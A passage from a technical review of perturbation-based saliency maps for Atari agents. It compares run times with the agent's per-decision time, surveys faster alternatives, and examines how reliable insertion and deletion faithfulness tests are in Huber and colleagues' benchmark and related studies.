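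The problem of perturbation A also applies to the lives display. In Breakout, the maps mainly marked the ball for agents trained with a discount factor of 0.9, and the number of lives for agents trained with 0.9999, which gives distant rewards almost full weight. Guo and colleagues read this as attention to things that matter only in the long run. But they used the blur method's actor score, so the lives display could be prominent on the map without having influenced any move.

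## Measured run times on Atari and the time an agent has per decision

A perturbation-based saliency map for an Atari agent can take from a third of a second to half a minute to compute. A researcher with a few hundred stored frames can wait that long, but someone who wants to know why an agent is about to act during a running game has much less time, because an Atari agent usually makes a new decision every 67 milliseconds.

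### How the cost grows

The time for one map is roughly a product of two numbers:

time per map = number of perturbed inputs × time per input

The time per input includes altering the frame as well as running the network on it. For a square patch of n × n pixels that moves by its own width, Limmer (2020), in *Implementation and Comparison of Occlusion-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, a bachelor's thesis, gives the number of inputs as

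N = ⌈H/n⌉ · ⌈W/n⌉

where H and W are the height and width of the screen in pixels and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Halving the width of the patch therefore quadruples the number of inputs. On an 84 by 84 pixel screen, a 10-pixel patch needs only 81 inputs, compared with 7,056 for single pixels.

With RISE and LIME, the researcher sets the number of masks or samples directly, so halving that number only halves the number of inputs.

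The blur method takes 256 blurred frames to make one map when it scores every fifth pixel. Greydanus and colleagues drew one map for the actor and another for the critic. Their published code makes the two maps in separate calls, so the pair takes 512 blurred frames. Half of these are unnecessary in principle, because the actor and critic are two outputs of the same network and a single run yields both.

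### Timings on one graphics card

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber and colleagues timed all their settings on one computer with an Nvidia GeForce GTX TITAN X, a 2015 graphics card (GPU). Each time is an average over 10 game states. The last column of the table gives the time divided by the number of inputs.

| Method and setting | Inputs | Seconds per map | Milliseconds per input |
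|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity, 1-pixel black patch | 7,056 | 10.94 | 1.6 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity, 2-pixel black patch | 1,764 | 2.80 | 1.6 |
| Noise Sensitivity, radius 1 | 7,056 | 22.84 | 3.2 |
| Noise Sensitivity, radius 3 | 784 | 2.62 | 3.3 |
| Noise Sensitivity, radius 10 | 81 | 0.31 | 3.8 |
| SARFA, black circles, radius 1 | 7,056 | 12.05 | 1.7 |
| SARFA, blurred circles, radius 1 | 7,056 | 23.70 | 3.4 |
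| RISE, 3,000 masks | 3,000 | 5.09 | 1.7 |
| RISE, 1,000 masks | 1,000 | 1.54 | 1.5 |
| LIME, SLIC segmentation, 3,000 samples | 3,000 | 2.36 | 0.8 |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb segmentation, 2,000 samples | 2,000 | 22.03 | 11.0 |

Multiplying the number of inputs by the time per input fits the run times of the first four methods well. Widening the black patch from 1 pixel to 2 divided the number of inputs by 4 and the run time by 3.9. RISE alters the screen in a completely different way from Occlusion Sensitivity but takes almost the same time per input. On this computer, one perturbed input took about 1.6 milliseconds.

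Blurring about doubled that time. The two SARFA rows use the same formula and the same number of circles, so the extra 1.7 milliseconds come from the blur. Much of this extra time looks avoidable. In the formula of Greydanus and colleagues, the blurred copy of the frame is the same for every position, so a program needs to calculate it only once per frame. The bell-shaped masks don't depend on the frame, so a program can reuse them for the whole game. The benchmark's timings suggest that its program repeated some of this work at every position.

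LIME's run time does not fit the product, because much of it can go into segmenting the screen, painting out superpixels and fitting the linear model. The slowest LIME map took 33.64 seconds with Felzenszwalb segmentation, 12.50 seconds with Quickshift and 3.87 seconds with SLIC, which produces relatively large segments. Each sample in the last row of the table took 11 milliseconds. The same network processed a sample in less than 1 millisecond with SLIC, so it accounted for less than a tenth of those 11 milliseconds, and a faster network would have saved little time.

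These differences make it hard to rank the methods by speed. Huber and colleagues describe LIME as the slowest of the five. Limmer, who later co-wrote the benchmark, had earlier timed four of the methods on 1,000 Pac-Man frames and found that RISE and Noise Sensitivity were slower than LIME. Occlusion Sensitivity was fastest in both comparisons. A method's settings can affect run time more than the choice of method. A blur map with radius 1 took 74 times as long as one with radius 10.

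Run times also limited what the benchmark could test. Some of the settings with the best faithfulness scores took more than 10 seconds per map, so Huber and colleagues used the best settings that took up to three seconds. They needed maps for 1,000 states in each of four games. For the randomisation test, which replaces the network's learned weights with random ones layer by layer, they needed five more maps per state, one for each layer. That makes 24,000 maps per method, which take almost 19 hours at 2.80 seconds each and more than six days at 22.84 seconds each.

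### How much fits into one decision

The Atari 2600 shows 60 frames a second. Agents usually hold each action for four frames, which gives 15 decisions a second, or one every 67 milliseconds. When Mnih and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network, they held actions for three frames in Space Invaders, or 50 milliseconds per decision, because the lasers blink and were invisible to an agent that saw only every fourth frame.

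The agent needs one forward pass to choose its action, which leaves 65 milliseconds, enough for about 40 perturbed inputs at 1.6 milliseconds each. A 6 by 6 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, takes 36 inputs and about 58 milliseconds, but a 7 by 7 grid takes too long. With the slower blur, there is time for fewer than 20 inputs, enough for a 4 by 4 grid.

A 14-pixel patch is a sixth of the screen's width. In Pac-Man, it can hide the player's character, a ghost and a stretch of corridor at once, so the map cannot show which of them mattered.

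No setting in the benchmark produces a map within the 67 milliseconds an agent has per decision. A map with 2-pixel black patches takes as long as 42 decisions, and one with 1-pixel patches takes 164. The fastest blur map in the table takes almost five. At 1.6 milliseconds per input, a map with 10-pixel black patches, the coarsest the researchers tried, would take 0.13 seconds, or about two decisions. RISE with 500 masks, the fewest they tried, would take 0.8 seconds, or 12 decisions. The common complaint that perturbation maps are too slow to make while the agent is running is correct for this hardware and code.

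The limit of 67 milliseconds is partly a convention. Most research uses an emulator, a program that imitates the console and waits as long as the agent needs to choose its next action. The limit applies when a person watches at normal speed, or when the agent plays on a physical console through a camera and a device that works the controls. Some agents also decide much less often. Researchers have trained agents that play Seaquest well while holding each action for 180 frames, or three seconds, which is long enough to compute a complete map with 2-pixel patches.

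### Batches and faster hardware

A GPU is fast because it does thousands of calculations at once. To use it well, a program sends many inputs through the network together in a batch. If it sends one small frame at a time, most of the GPU sits idle, and most of the time goes into starting each calculation and moving data.

Perturbation methods suit batching because each perturbation can be chosen without knowing the results of the others. A program can therefore prepare all the perturbed frames in advance, whether they use patches, the masks in RISE or the samples in LIME. Batching also works for agents with an internal memory, because the blur method changes only the current frame and every frame in the batch can start from the same stored memory. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the finished map is identical to one made by processing the frames one at a time.

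Huber and colleagues do not say whether their program ran the frames singly or in batches, but their timings suggest that it used the GPU inefficiently for most methods. LIME with SLIC took only 0.8 milliseconds per sample, including segmentation and fitting, and each sample requires a run of the same network on the same computer. A forward pass can therefore take less than the 1.6 milliseconds reported for a black patch. LIME was probably faster because its standard software sends samples to the network 10 at a time by default, while the programs for the other methods sent them one by one.

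A rough calculation suggests that nearly all of the 1.6 milliseconds per frame was spent on something other than the network's arithmetic. The usual deep Q-network for Atari has three convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the screen, and two fully connected layers. One forward pass takes about 9 million multiplications and about as many additions. The TITAN X can in theory do about 6 trillion such operations a second, so the arithmetic for one frame would take about 3 microseconds, around 500 times less than 1.6 milliseconds.

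No program reaches the theoretical speed, and small networks usually run much slower. If batches run at a tenth of that speed, each frame takes about 31 microseconds.

| Perturbed inputs | One at a time, 1.6 ms each | In batches, 31 μs each |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.41 s | 8 ms |
| 1,764 | 2.8 s | 55 ms |
| 7,056 | 11 s | 219 ms |

On these assumptions, a map with 2-pixel patches would just fit into the time for one decision, even on the card from 2015. The right-hand column is estimated rather than measured, and it leaves out the time to make the perturbed frames. For 2-pixel patches, these frames contain about 50 million numbers, so the program would have to create them on the GPU instead of copying them from main memory.

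A newer GPU alone might help little. If most of the 1.6 milliseconds is the delay of starting each calculation, a GPU with 10 times the computing power would still be idle most of the time. Large batches would make use of the extra power, and such a GPU could then process all 7,056 single-pixel perturbations in about 22 milliseconds, again assuming it runs at a tenth of its theoretical speed.

The long run times for Atari agents therefore seem to come more from the software than from perturbing the input. This conclusion does not carry over to large networks. The deep Q-network has fewer than 2 million weights, whereas a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements, typically has billions. A single forward pass through such a model can already keep much of a GPU busy, which leaves little idle capacity for processing a batch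 of inputs.

Suppose such a robot policy needs 100 milliseconds per pass and sees an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A coarse grid of 14-pixel patches takes 256 passes, or about 26 seconds, and a grid of 2-pixel patches takes 12,544 passes, or 21 minutes. Spreading the work over eight GPUs would reduce the 26 seconds to just over three, which is still more than 30 times as long as one decision takes.

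Robots also often have continuous actions, such as the angle of a joint, instead of a short list of moves. Huber and colleagues note that the saliency methods they tested need further adjustment for such agents. SARFA, for example, compares the chosen action with all the others, which it can't do directly when there are infinitely many.

### Live maps and maps made after play

People have mostly used saliency maps to study an agent after it has played, when a delay matters much less. Greydanus and colleagues first let their agent play, in one example for 2,771 steps of Breakout, and store the frames, the outputs and the contents of the agent's memory. Their program then goes back to a chosen frame and makes the maps. *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an example from the XAITK software toolkit, applies the blur method to Breakout and also stores the state of the game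 after every step.

For this kind of work, total computation matters more than the delay for one map. Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of 2,000-frame episodes. At 256 blurred frames per map, one episode takes 512,000 forward passes for the actor and as many again for the critic. They do not report how long this took. At the benchmark's 3.3 milliseconds per blurred frame, the actor and critic together would take just under an hour, or almost a full day if every pixel were scored.

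A researcher who wants to understand one mistake needs far fewer maps. With 1-pixel black patches, mapping the last 10 decisions before an agent loses a life takes less than two minutes on the TITAN X, so there is little reason to accept a coarse map. Even the slowest settings are practical if the researcher picks a few informative states from a whole game.

How soon a map is needed in live use depends on the viewer's role. An operator who has to approve each action needs the map within the decision time, or the agent has to wait. A person who only monitors the agent can use a map that appears a few seconds late, and couldn't read 15 maps a second anyway. A copy of the network on a second computer can make these maps without slowing the agent down, because the computation requires only the current state. Even with the benchmark's code, this setup could show a new map with 2-pixel patches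 every 2.8 seconds.

A late map is less useful if the situation changes quickly. In Breakout, the ball may cross the screen several times in 2.8 seconds, so the display would have to show the old frame next to the live game. The delay hardly matters for a slow decision, such as a move in chess. Huber and colleagues mention healthcare and robotics as areas where agents are coming into use. A delay of a few seconds is probably acceptable for most treatment recommendations, but not for a robot that is about to hit something.

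### Faster ways to make a map

**Coarser grids** are the easiest change because they need no new method. They save a great deal of time, but each score covers a larger area, and in the benchmark's tests the faster settings generally produced less faithful maps. A program could limit this loss by starting with a coarse grid and dividing only the patches with high scores. For example, covering the screen with 36 patches of 14×14 pixels and then dividing the four highest-scoring ones into 2×2-pixel patches would take 36 + 4 × 49 = 232 inputs instead of 1,764. This works only if the coarse scores are a good guide to which patches need dividing. If a large patch hides one object that raises the Q-value and another that lowers it, the two effects may cancel, and the program would not divide that patch.

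**Whole objects** can replace patches as the units of the map, as in Iyer and colleagues' 2018 work on Pac-Man. A screen with 12 objects, including the ghosts, the power pills and the score display, requires 12 perturbed inputs, which take about 19 milliseconds at the benchmark's speed. Puri and colleagues' chess maps also treat each piece as a unit. They needed at most 30 altered positions, because a position has at most 32 pieces and the kings were never removed. However, Stockfish may take much longer to evaluate a position than a small network takes for a forward pass.

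Maps of this kind are quick and easy to read, but another program first has to find the objects, and the map can mark only what that program recognises. A method with a fixed list of ghosts, pills and fruit would miss the hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues added to the top of the screen. This is a serious weakness if the map is meant to show whether an agent relies on something unexpected.

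Gradient maps need no perturbed inputs. Greydanus and colleagues include one in their code for comparison. It gives a separate value for every pixel and takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which calculates the gradient. A backward pass usually takes one to two times as much computation as a forward pass, so the whole map takes about as much as running two or three perturbed inputs.

Computing a gradient map requires access to the inside of the network, and the map shows the effect of a tiny change in a pixel rather than the effect of removing an object. For example, if a network responds fully to a ghost as soon as it is faintly visible, a small change in the ghost's brightness has no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though removing the ghost would change the action.

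Greydanus and colleagues rejected gradient maps as hard to read after judging them by eye, and the display may have influenced them. Their code scales the colours of each map by a hand-set "fudge factor", which is 1 for the actor's gradient map and 200 for its blur map. Some adjustment is reasonable because the raw scores differ in size, but the factors affect how prominent the highlights look.

**Relevance propagation** also takes about one forward pass and one backward pass. The researcher has to choose the rule for dividing the output among the neurons. The rules depend on the type of layer, so a new kind of network may need new ones. Fast methods can also produce unfaithful maps. Other researchers found that some versions of both gradient methods and relevance propagation produce maps that depend very little on what an image classifier has learned.

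In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) added an **attention module** to the part of a standard Atari network that extracts features from the screen. The module learns to give some places more weight than others, and these weights can serve as a saliency map. The agent has to calculate them to choose each action, so the map is ready in time for every decision.

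Nikulin and colleagues call the method a free lunch because their agents performed about as well as agents without the module. However, an existing agent without the module needs retraining, and the new agent may play differently from the one the researcher wanted to understand. The module may also give a high weight to a place that later layers do not use, so only a perturbation or a similar test can show whether hiding that place would change the action.

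A second network can learn to predict the map. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) trained a network to produce a mask that hides the parts of a photograph a classifier depends on. The trained network needs only one forward pass for each new photograph. Training uses the classifier's gradients, so the classifier cannot be a complete black box, despite the paper's title.

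Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) took a similar approach in *FastSHAP*, but trained their network to predict a precise target, the Shapley values. The Shapley value of each part of the input is its average effect over all combinations of the other parts being present or missing. Calculating these values exactly for even 36 patches would take 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, perturbed inputs. FastSHAP learns to estimate them from randomly chosen combinations, without using exact values as training examples.

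Both methods come from classification, and the approach is harder to use with an agent. An agent keeps changing during training, so a researcher who wants to follow it would have to keep retraining the second network. The agent's actions also determine which states it meets. If it reaches a part of the game that was rare in the second network's training data, the predicted map may be wrong without looking wrong, and operators would most want an explanation in unfamiliar situations. A program can guard against this by occasionally making a slow map of the same state and comparing it with the predicted one.

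## The insertion test and what it found about faithfulness

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber and colleagues used an insertion test to measure faithfulness and found that faster settings tended to make less faithful maps. In this test, a program covers the whole screen and then restores the pixels from most to least important according to the map. If the map marks what the agent uses, the agent's output should recover after only a few pixels. The scores depend heavily on what covers the pixels and on which output the researchers record.

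### How the benchmark ran the test

Petsiuk and colleagues had used the same kind of test on image classifiers when they introduced RISE. For agents, Huber and colleagues ran it as follows for each game state:

1. Note which action the agent chooses on the intact screen.
2. Cover all 7,056 pixels.
3. Uncover the 84 pixels with the highest saliency scores, about 1.2% of the screen, run the network and record the output for the chosen action.
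4. Repeat with the next 84 pixels until the screen is complete, which takes 84 steps.
5. Plot the output at each step and calculate the area under the curve.

For LIME, the program restored whole superpixels in order of importance and the pixels within each one in random order.

In the invented game from the first section, the Q-value of "right" is the sum of 4 for a visible ball, 3 for the paddle and 2 for the score display, and the wall adds nothing. A faithful map ranks the regions in that order, and restoring them by rank takes the Q-value from 0 to 4, 7, 9 and 9. Restoring them in the reverse order takes it from 0 to 0, 2, 5 and 9. The areas under these two curves, divided by the final Q-value of 9, are 0.68 and 0.32. Random orders average 0.50.

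The researchers averaged the areas over 1,000 states in each of four games: Pac-Man, Frostbite, Space Invaders and Breakout. They also ran the test on maps of random numbers. If a method scores no higher than these random maps, the test gives no evidence that its maps mark what the agent uses.

### Two outputs and two fills

Huber and colleagues ran the test once with the Q-value, which they treat as a measure of the state-value, and once with the advantage. This doesn't fully separate the state-value from the advantage, because the Q-value still contains the advantage.

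The insertion test also used two fills, the values that replace the covered pixels. One was black, which on most Atari screens acts much like deleting objects. The other was random noise, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Combining the two fills with the two outputs gives four variants of the test.

In Pac-Man, the Q-values were around 1 in some states and around 50 in others, so a few states could dominate the average. Huber and colleagues compared three ways to handle this on 28 variants of Occlusion Sensitivity and chose the one with the lowest standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the areas vary from state to state. They divided each Q-value by the Q-value for the intact screen, so every curve ends at 1, and left the advantages as raw numbers.

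Rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1 with the formula (x − b)/(t − b) worked worst. Here x is the current output, b the output for the fully covered screen and t the output for the intact one. The agents sometimes valued the covered screen more highly than the intact one, which makes t − b negative and turns the curve upside down. If b and t are almost equal, the result becomes very large. For the advantage, the SD reached 165 with this formula but never exceeded 1.42 with the raw numbers.

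A low SD is a doubtful reason to prefer one option, because the SD depends on the units. Dividing Q-values by numbers as large as 50 lowers their SD whether or not it makes the test more reliable.

### Results with a black fill

The table shows the mean area and the SD across states. A higher mean area is better. For LIME, each row shows the result for the best of the three segmentation algorithms.

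| Game and output | Occlusion | SARFA | Noise Sensitivity | RISE | Best LIME | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 ± 3.2 | 0.83 ± 1.8 | 0.66 ± 0.8 | 1.01 ± 1.8 | 2.83 ± 5.3 | 0.53 ± 0.8 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 ± 1.6 | 1.70 ± 0.8 | 0.15 ± 0.3 | 0.21 ± 0.4 | 0.94 ± 0.5 | 0.06 ± 0.3 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 ± 3.1 | 1.53 ± 1.6 | 0.58 ± 0.2 | 2.40 ± 1.7 | 5.12 ± 4.1 | 0.51 ± 0.4 |
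| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 ± 0.9 | 1.22 ± 0.9 | 0.20 ± 0.2 | 0.25 ± 0.3 | 0.28 ± 0.4 | 0.16 ± 0.2 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 ± 0.2 | 0.74 ± 0.2 | 0.73 ± 0.1 | 0.89 ± 0.1 | 1.11 ± 0.3 | 0.56 ± 0.1 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 ± 0.4 | 0.59 ± 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.3 | 0.21 ± 0.2 | 0.29 ± 0.2 | 0.13 ± 0.2 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 ± 4.2 | 1.97 ± 2.0 | 3.04 ± 4.2 | 3.39 ± 4.2 | 7.48 ± 9.6 | 2.13 ± 3.1 |
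| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 ± 0.5 | 0.53 ± 1.1 | 0.19 ± 0.6 | 0.29 ± 0.6 | 0.71 ± 1.4 | 0.07 ± 0.2 |

In Pac-Man, SARFA scores highest for the advantage (1.70, compared with 0.06 for random maps) and Occlusion Sensitivity scores highest for the Q-value (3.08, compared with 0.53). SARFA also scores highest for the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders, as expected from its focus on the chosen action. Occlusion Sensitivity scores highest for the Q-value in Frostbite and comes close to LIME in Space Invaders.

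The SDs are large because the states vary widely, but an average over many states is much more precise than any single result. The standard error, which is the typical error of the average if the states are independent, is the SD divided by the square root of 1,000. For SARFA's advantage score in Pac-Man it is 0.025, so SARFA's lead over random maps cannot plausibly be chance. Occlusion Sensitivity's lead over LIME on the Q-value in Pac-Man is less certain, because the gap is 0.25 and its standard error is about 0.20.

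### Random maps and the random fill

With noise as the fill, most of these leads disappeared. For the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps scored higher than every method, averaging 0.40 ± 1.2 and 0.89 ± 4.2 respectively. The "Gap" columns show how far each method fell below random maps, in standard errors of the difference.

| Method | Frostbite | Gap | Space Invaders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
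| Occlusion Sensitivity | 0.31 ± 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.76 ± 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.38 ± 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.83 ± 3.4 | 0.4 |
| SARFA | 0.20 ± 1.2 | 3.7 | 0.79 ± 3.7 | 0.6 |
| RISE | 0.35 ± 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.66 ± 2.8 | 1.4 |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 0.20 ± 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.87 ± 4.3 | 0.1 |
| LIME, Quickshift | 0.24 ± 1.3 | 2.9 | 0.76 ± 3.7 | 0.7 |
| LIME, SLIC | 0.23 ± 1.3 | 3.0 | 0.87 ± 3.6 | 0.1 |

In Space Invaders, every gap is less than about two standard errors and could easily be chance, so the data show no clear difference between any method and random maps. In Frostbite, SARFA and all three versions of LIME appear to be worse than random, but even the largest gap, 0.20, is about a sixth of the standard deviation of the random maps' scores.

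These calculations treat the states as independent and the methods as tested on separate states. But the states came from a continuous stream of play, so neighbouring ones are similar, and 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent states would. Comparing two methods state by state could be more precise, but the published averages and SDs are not enough for that.

Random maps also did well with the Q-value. With the random fill, they scored 0.85 in Pac-Man and 0.88 in Frostbite, higher than every method except RISE, which scored 1.10 and 0.92. RISE came closest to working in all four variants. With a black fill, however, it scored far below SARFA on the advantage, and far below Occlusion Sensitivity on the Q-value in Pac-Man and Frostbite.

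Breakout was the exception to most of these patterns. Versions of LIME did best in three of the four variants, and LIME with SLIC segmentation came first or second in all of them. Occlusion Sensitivity, which was strong in the other games with a black fill, scored slightly below random maps on the advantage. Breakout also had the largest standard deviations, up to 9.7. Huber and colleagues do not explain why this game differs.

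They conclude that no method did well in all four variants, although they had tried to choose settings that suited both fills and both outputs. In their view, none of the methods can show in general which part of the input mattered most. SARFA with black patches can show which objects' presence affected the choice of action, and Occlusion Sensitivity with black patches can do the same for the agent's evaluation of the situation. They advise researchers to decide on the question before picking a method.

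### What a high score can mean

The main results for Occlusion Sensitivity, SARFA and LIME come from maps made by painting regions black. When the test also uses black, the map and the test measure responses to the same kind of change. When Huber and colleagues replaced the black in Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA with grey and blur, both methods' scores generally improved on the test with random fill and got worse on the test with black fill. A low score can therefore mean that the map is wrong or only that the map and the test used different fills.

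Huber and colleagues did not use a deletion test, which starts from the intact screen and covers the most important pixels first, because they felt it was too similar to the way perturbation methods make maps. Insertion only partly avoids this similarity, because a screen that shows only the top 10% of pixels is identical to one that hides the bottom 90%. An insertion test therefore produces the same screens as a deletion test that covers the least important pixels first, but in reverse order. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a paper on explanations for classifiers, uses this equivalence in a proof. The two tests do emphasise different screens. Nearly everything is hidden early in an insertion test, whereas a sliding patch hides only a small area.

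A score above 1 for the Q-value is odd if the test measures recovery, because every curve ends at 1. Huber and colleagues do not state the scale of the horizontal axis, but if it runs from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is the average output. The 5.65 for Occlusion Sensitivity in Frostbite would then mean that partly restored screens had, on average, more than five times the Q-value of the original screen. Dividing by the original Q-value also gives extra weight to states where that value is low. If partial screens raise the Q-value by 9, the ratio is 10 in a state with an original value of 1 but only 1.18 in a state with a value of 50.

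Such an overshoot can occur when a map ranks last a region that lowers the Q-value. Suppose that an enemy replaces the wall in the invented game and lowers the Q-value by 5, so the intact screen has a Q-value of 4. Occlusion Sensitivity gives the enemy the lowest score because covering it raises the Q-value. The test then restores the ball, paddle, score display and enemy in that order, with Q-values of 4, 7, 9 and 4, and the area is 1.38. If a map instead ranks regions by the size of their effect, the test restores the enemy first. The Q-values are then −5, −1, 2 and 4, and the area is −0.13, far below the 0.50 of random maps, even though the enemy has the largest effect on the agent's output.

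Noise Sensitivity squares the changes in Q-value and so loses their direction. A ghost that lowers the Q-value can therefore appear near the top of its map and reduce its insertion score. The test also records the Q-value of only one action, whereas Noise Sensitivity adds up the changes for all of them. Its low scores may partly reflect these mismatches, so they are weak evidence that its maps mark things the agent ignores.

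The problem of screens unlike any in training is worst in the first steps of the test, when only a few dozen pixels are visible and the rest are black or noise.

### Deleting pixels while the agent plays

The master's thesis *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Helmboldt, 2022) used the agent's game score instead of its Q-values. At every step of a Breakout game, the program made a saliency map of the intact screen, painted the highest-ranked pixels black and let the agent choose its action from the damaged screen. Errors could therefore accumulate over a whole game. If the map is good, blacking out very few pixels should ruin the agent's play.

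Helmboldt tested two deep Q-network agents, one that normally scored 38 points and one that scored 380, and deleted up to 10% of the pixels. The table shows the percentage of pixels deleted when the score first fell below 5% of its normal level. Random play rarely scores more than 5% of the stronger agent's normal score.

| Method | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.3% | 0.5% |
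| Plain gradients | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Guided Grad-CAM (gradients) | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| LIME, Quickshift | Not reached | 1.4% |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Grad-CAM (gradients) | Not reached | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients) | Not reached | Not reached |

For the stronger agent, relevance propagation needed only about 35 of the 7,056 pixels, which covered the ball and part of the paddle. Helmboldt concluded that relevance propagation was the most correct method but recommended using it with RISE for a more complete explanation.

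The LIME results are more surprising. With Quickshift segmentation, the program deleted a horizontal strip of bricks but left the ball and paddle visible, and the stronger agent still played almost as badly as if it were choosing actions at random. Helmboldt suggests that the agents use parts of the brick wall as reference points. If so, this may help explain why LIME did well on Breakout in the benchmark, since its superpixels can capture a whole row of bricks. But a missing strip in the middle of an otherwise intact wall is also unusual for an agent, and that alone could have disrupted its play.

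A score based on the percentage of pixels favours small objects. Deleting a row of bricks takes many more pixels than deleting a ball, even if the agent needs both equally. The black fill also favours relevance propagation, because many of its rules give no relevance to a pixel with the value 0. On a black background, such a map marks only visible objects, which are all that the black fill can remove. SmoothGrad did badly mainly because it marked empty background, which the deletion left unchanged. The test cannot show whether the agents used the emptiness of those areas.

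The evidence is also weak because the agent played only one game for each method and percentage. The weaker agent's score fluctuated so much that it sometimes doubled after a deletion. Relevance propagation crossed the threshold for that agent during a brief dip, and at other percentages the score was as high as 35% of normal. The result for the stronger agent is more convincing because its score dropped almost immediately and stayed low.

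### Evidence and remedies from image classifiers

Most research on the reliability of these tests concerns classifiers. According to Huber and colleagues, Tomsett and co-authors showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020) that such tests can be unreliable and sensitive to details such as the fill. Tomsett's team recommended using several versions of a test and looking for the reasons when they disagree. The benchmark follows that advice by using four variants. Its results show that the fill also matters for agents, as does the choice between Q-value and advantage, which has no direct counterpart in a classifier.

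One proposed remedy is to retrain the network. In ROAR (Remove and Retrain), researchers take each training image, delete the pixels that its saliency map marks as important, train a new classifier on the damaged images and measure how much accuracy drops. Damaged images are then no longer outside the classifier's training distribution. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, report that several saliency methods performed close to random in this test.

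Retraining is much less practical for agents than for classifiers. Each of Helmboldt's agents trained for at least 25 million iterations. Making a new map for each of 25 million states would take more than two years at 2.8 seconds per map, the benchmark's speed for 2-pixel black patches. The retrained agent might also play differently and reach different states. Even for a classifier, retraining changes the network under study, so the original may have depended on the deleted pixels even if the new network performs well without them.

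Another remedy, ROAD (Remove and Debias), keeps the original network and replaces deleted pixels with more natural-looking values estimated from the surrounding pixels. In an Atari game, this would often replace a deleted ball with black background, as a black fill already does. It would make more difference in crowded areas, such as a maze or a wall of bricks.

Poolpol and colleagues show how much an unnatural fill can distort a comparison. Their classifier sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. It was a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. They ran deletion tests on 116 scans with four ways of removing patches. The "black" fill was far darker than anything in the scans. In the last row of the table, the network skipped the deleted patches in its internal calculations instead of receiving a substitute. The scores are average confidence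 during deletion, so lower is better.

| Way of removing patches | Random order | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Skipping the patches | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With the black fill, the methods scored almost the same as a random order. All the scores were close to 0.333, the confidence of a random guess among three classes, probably because the first few black patches ruined the prediction wherever they were placed. When the network skipped the patches instead, even the worst method scored clearly better than a random order.

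In Poolpol and colleagues' deletion results, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places in every row, although their order changed. The way patches were removed had a larger effect on whether the test could distinguish good maps from random ones at all. Poolpol and colleagues say that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

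The study covers one classifier with an accuracy of only 57%, and its preferred remedy, skipping patches, works only for transformers. The deep Q-networks in the benchmark have convolutional layers, which cannot skip patches. Black is also much less extreme on an Atari screen than in these MRI scans, and with a black fill SARFA and Occlusion Sensitivity easily beat random maps in Pac-Man. The random fill may have affected the Atari agents much as the extreme black affected the MRI classifier, since both destroy the image in a way that was absent from the network's training data, but the benchmark's averages alone cannot confirm this.

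Poolpol and colleagues also found that part of a method's advantage came from explaining one class at a time. When they averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, the deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. Noise Sensitivity has a similar disadvantage when a test measures a single action.

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues note that faithfulness tests often conflict, and they write ten of them, including insertion and deletion, in a common form. They prove that if one set of scores is optimal for every possible combination of deleted regions, ranking regions by those scores is also optimal for insertion and deletion. The proof assumes that such scores exist, but they may not if regions interact, as when a ball matters only while the paddle is visible. It also assumes a single way of removing regions, so it does not resolve the conflict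 between black and random fills.

They then trained a network to predict maps for image, text and tabular models, and compared it with other methods on all ten tests. It had the best average rank, or tied for it, in all 12 tasks. But they had used the same ten tests to select its training examples, and they gave LIME only 10 samples per map, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 in the Atari benchmark. The tests also still ranked methods differently. For one ImageNet classifier, the winning method had an average rank of 4.4 among 15 methods, where winning every test would have given it a rank of 1.

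A more independent check is to build a model whose important inputs are known in advance. Researchers do this for classifiers by adding artificial features to the training images. Huber and colleagues consider it unclear how to do this for agents, because there is no fixed data set to alter and the added features may affect an agent's long-term decisions in unexpected ways. Greydanus and colleagues came close when they added hint pixels to Atari screens, since their agents learned by imitating an expert. Running the insertion test on such agents would show whether maps that mark the hint score higher than maps that miss it, and whether they still do when the fill changes.

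## A search over 4,918 settings and how the choice changes the map

An insertion score applies to one combination of settings, for example Occlusion Sensitivity with black patches 2 pixels wide. Before their final tests, Huber and colleagues searched through 4,918 combinations for their five methods. Changing the patch size or fill changes the map a method produces for the same state, and sometimes the new map scores no better than random numbers.

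### The ranges and the combined score

| Method | Settings tried |
|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | Patches of 1 to 10 pixels, black or grey, with or without a softmax |
| Noise Sensitivity | Blurred circles with a radius of 1 to 10 pixels |
| SARFA | Circles with a radius of 1 to 10 pixels, black or blurred |
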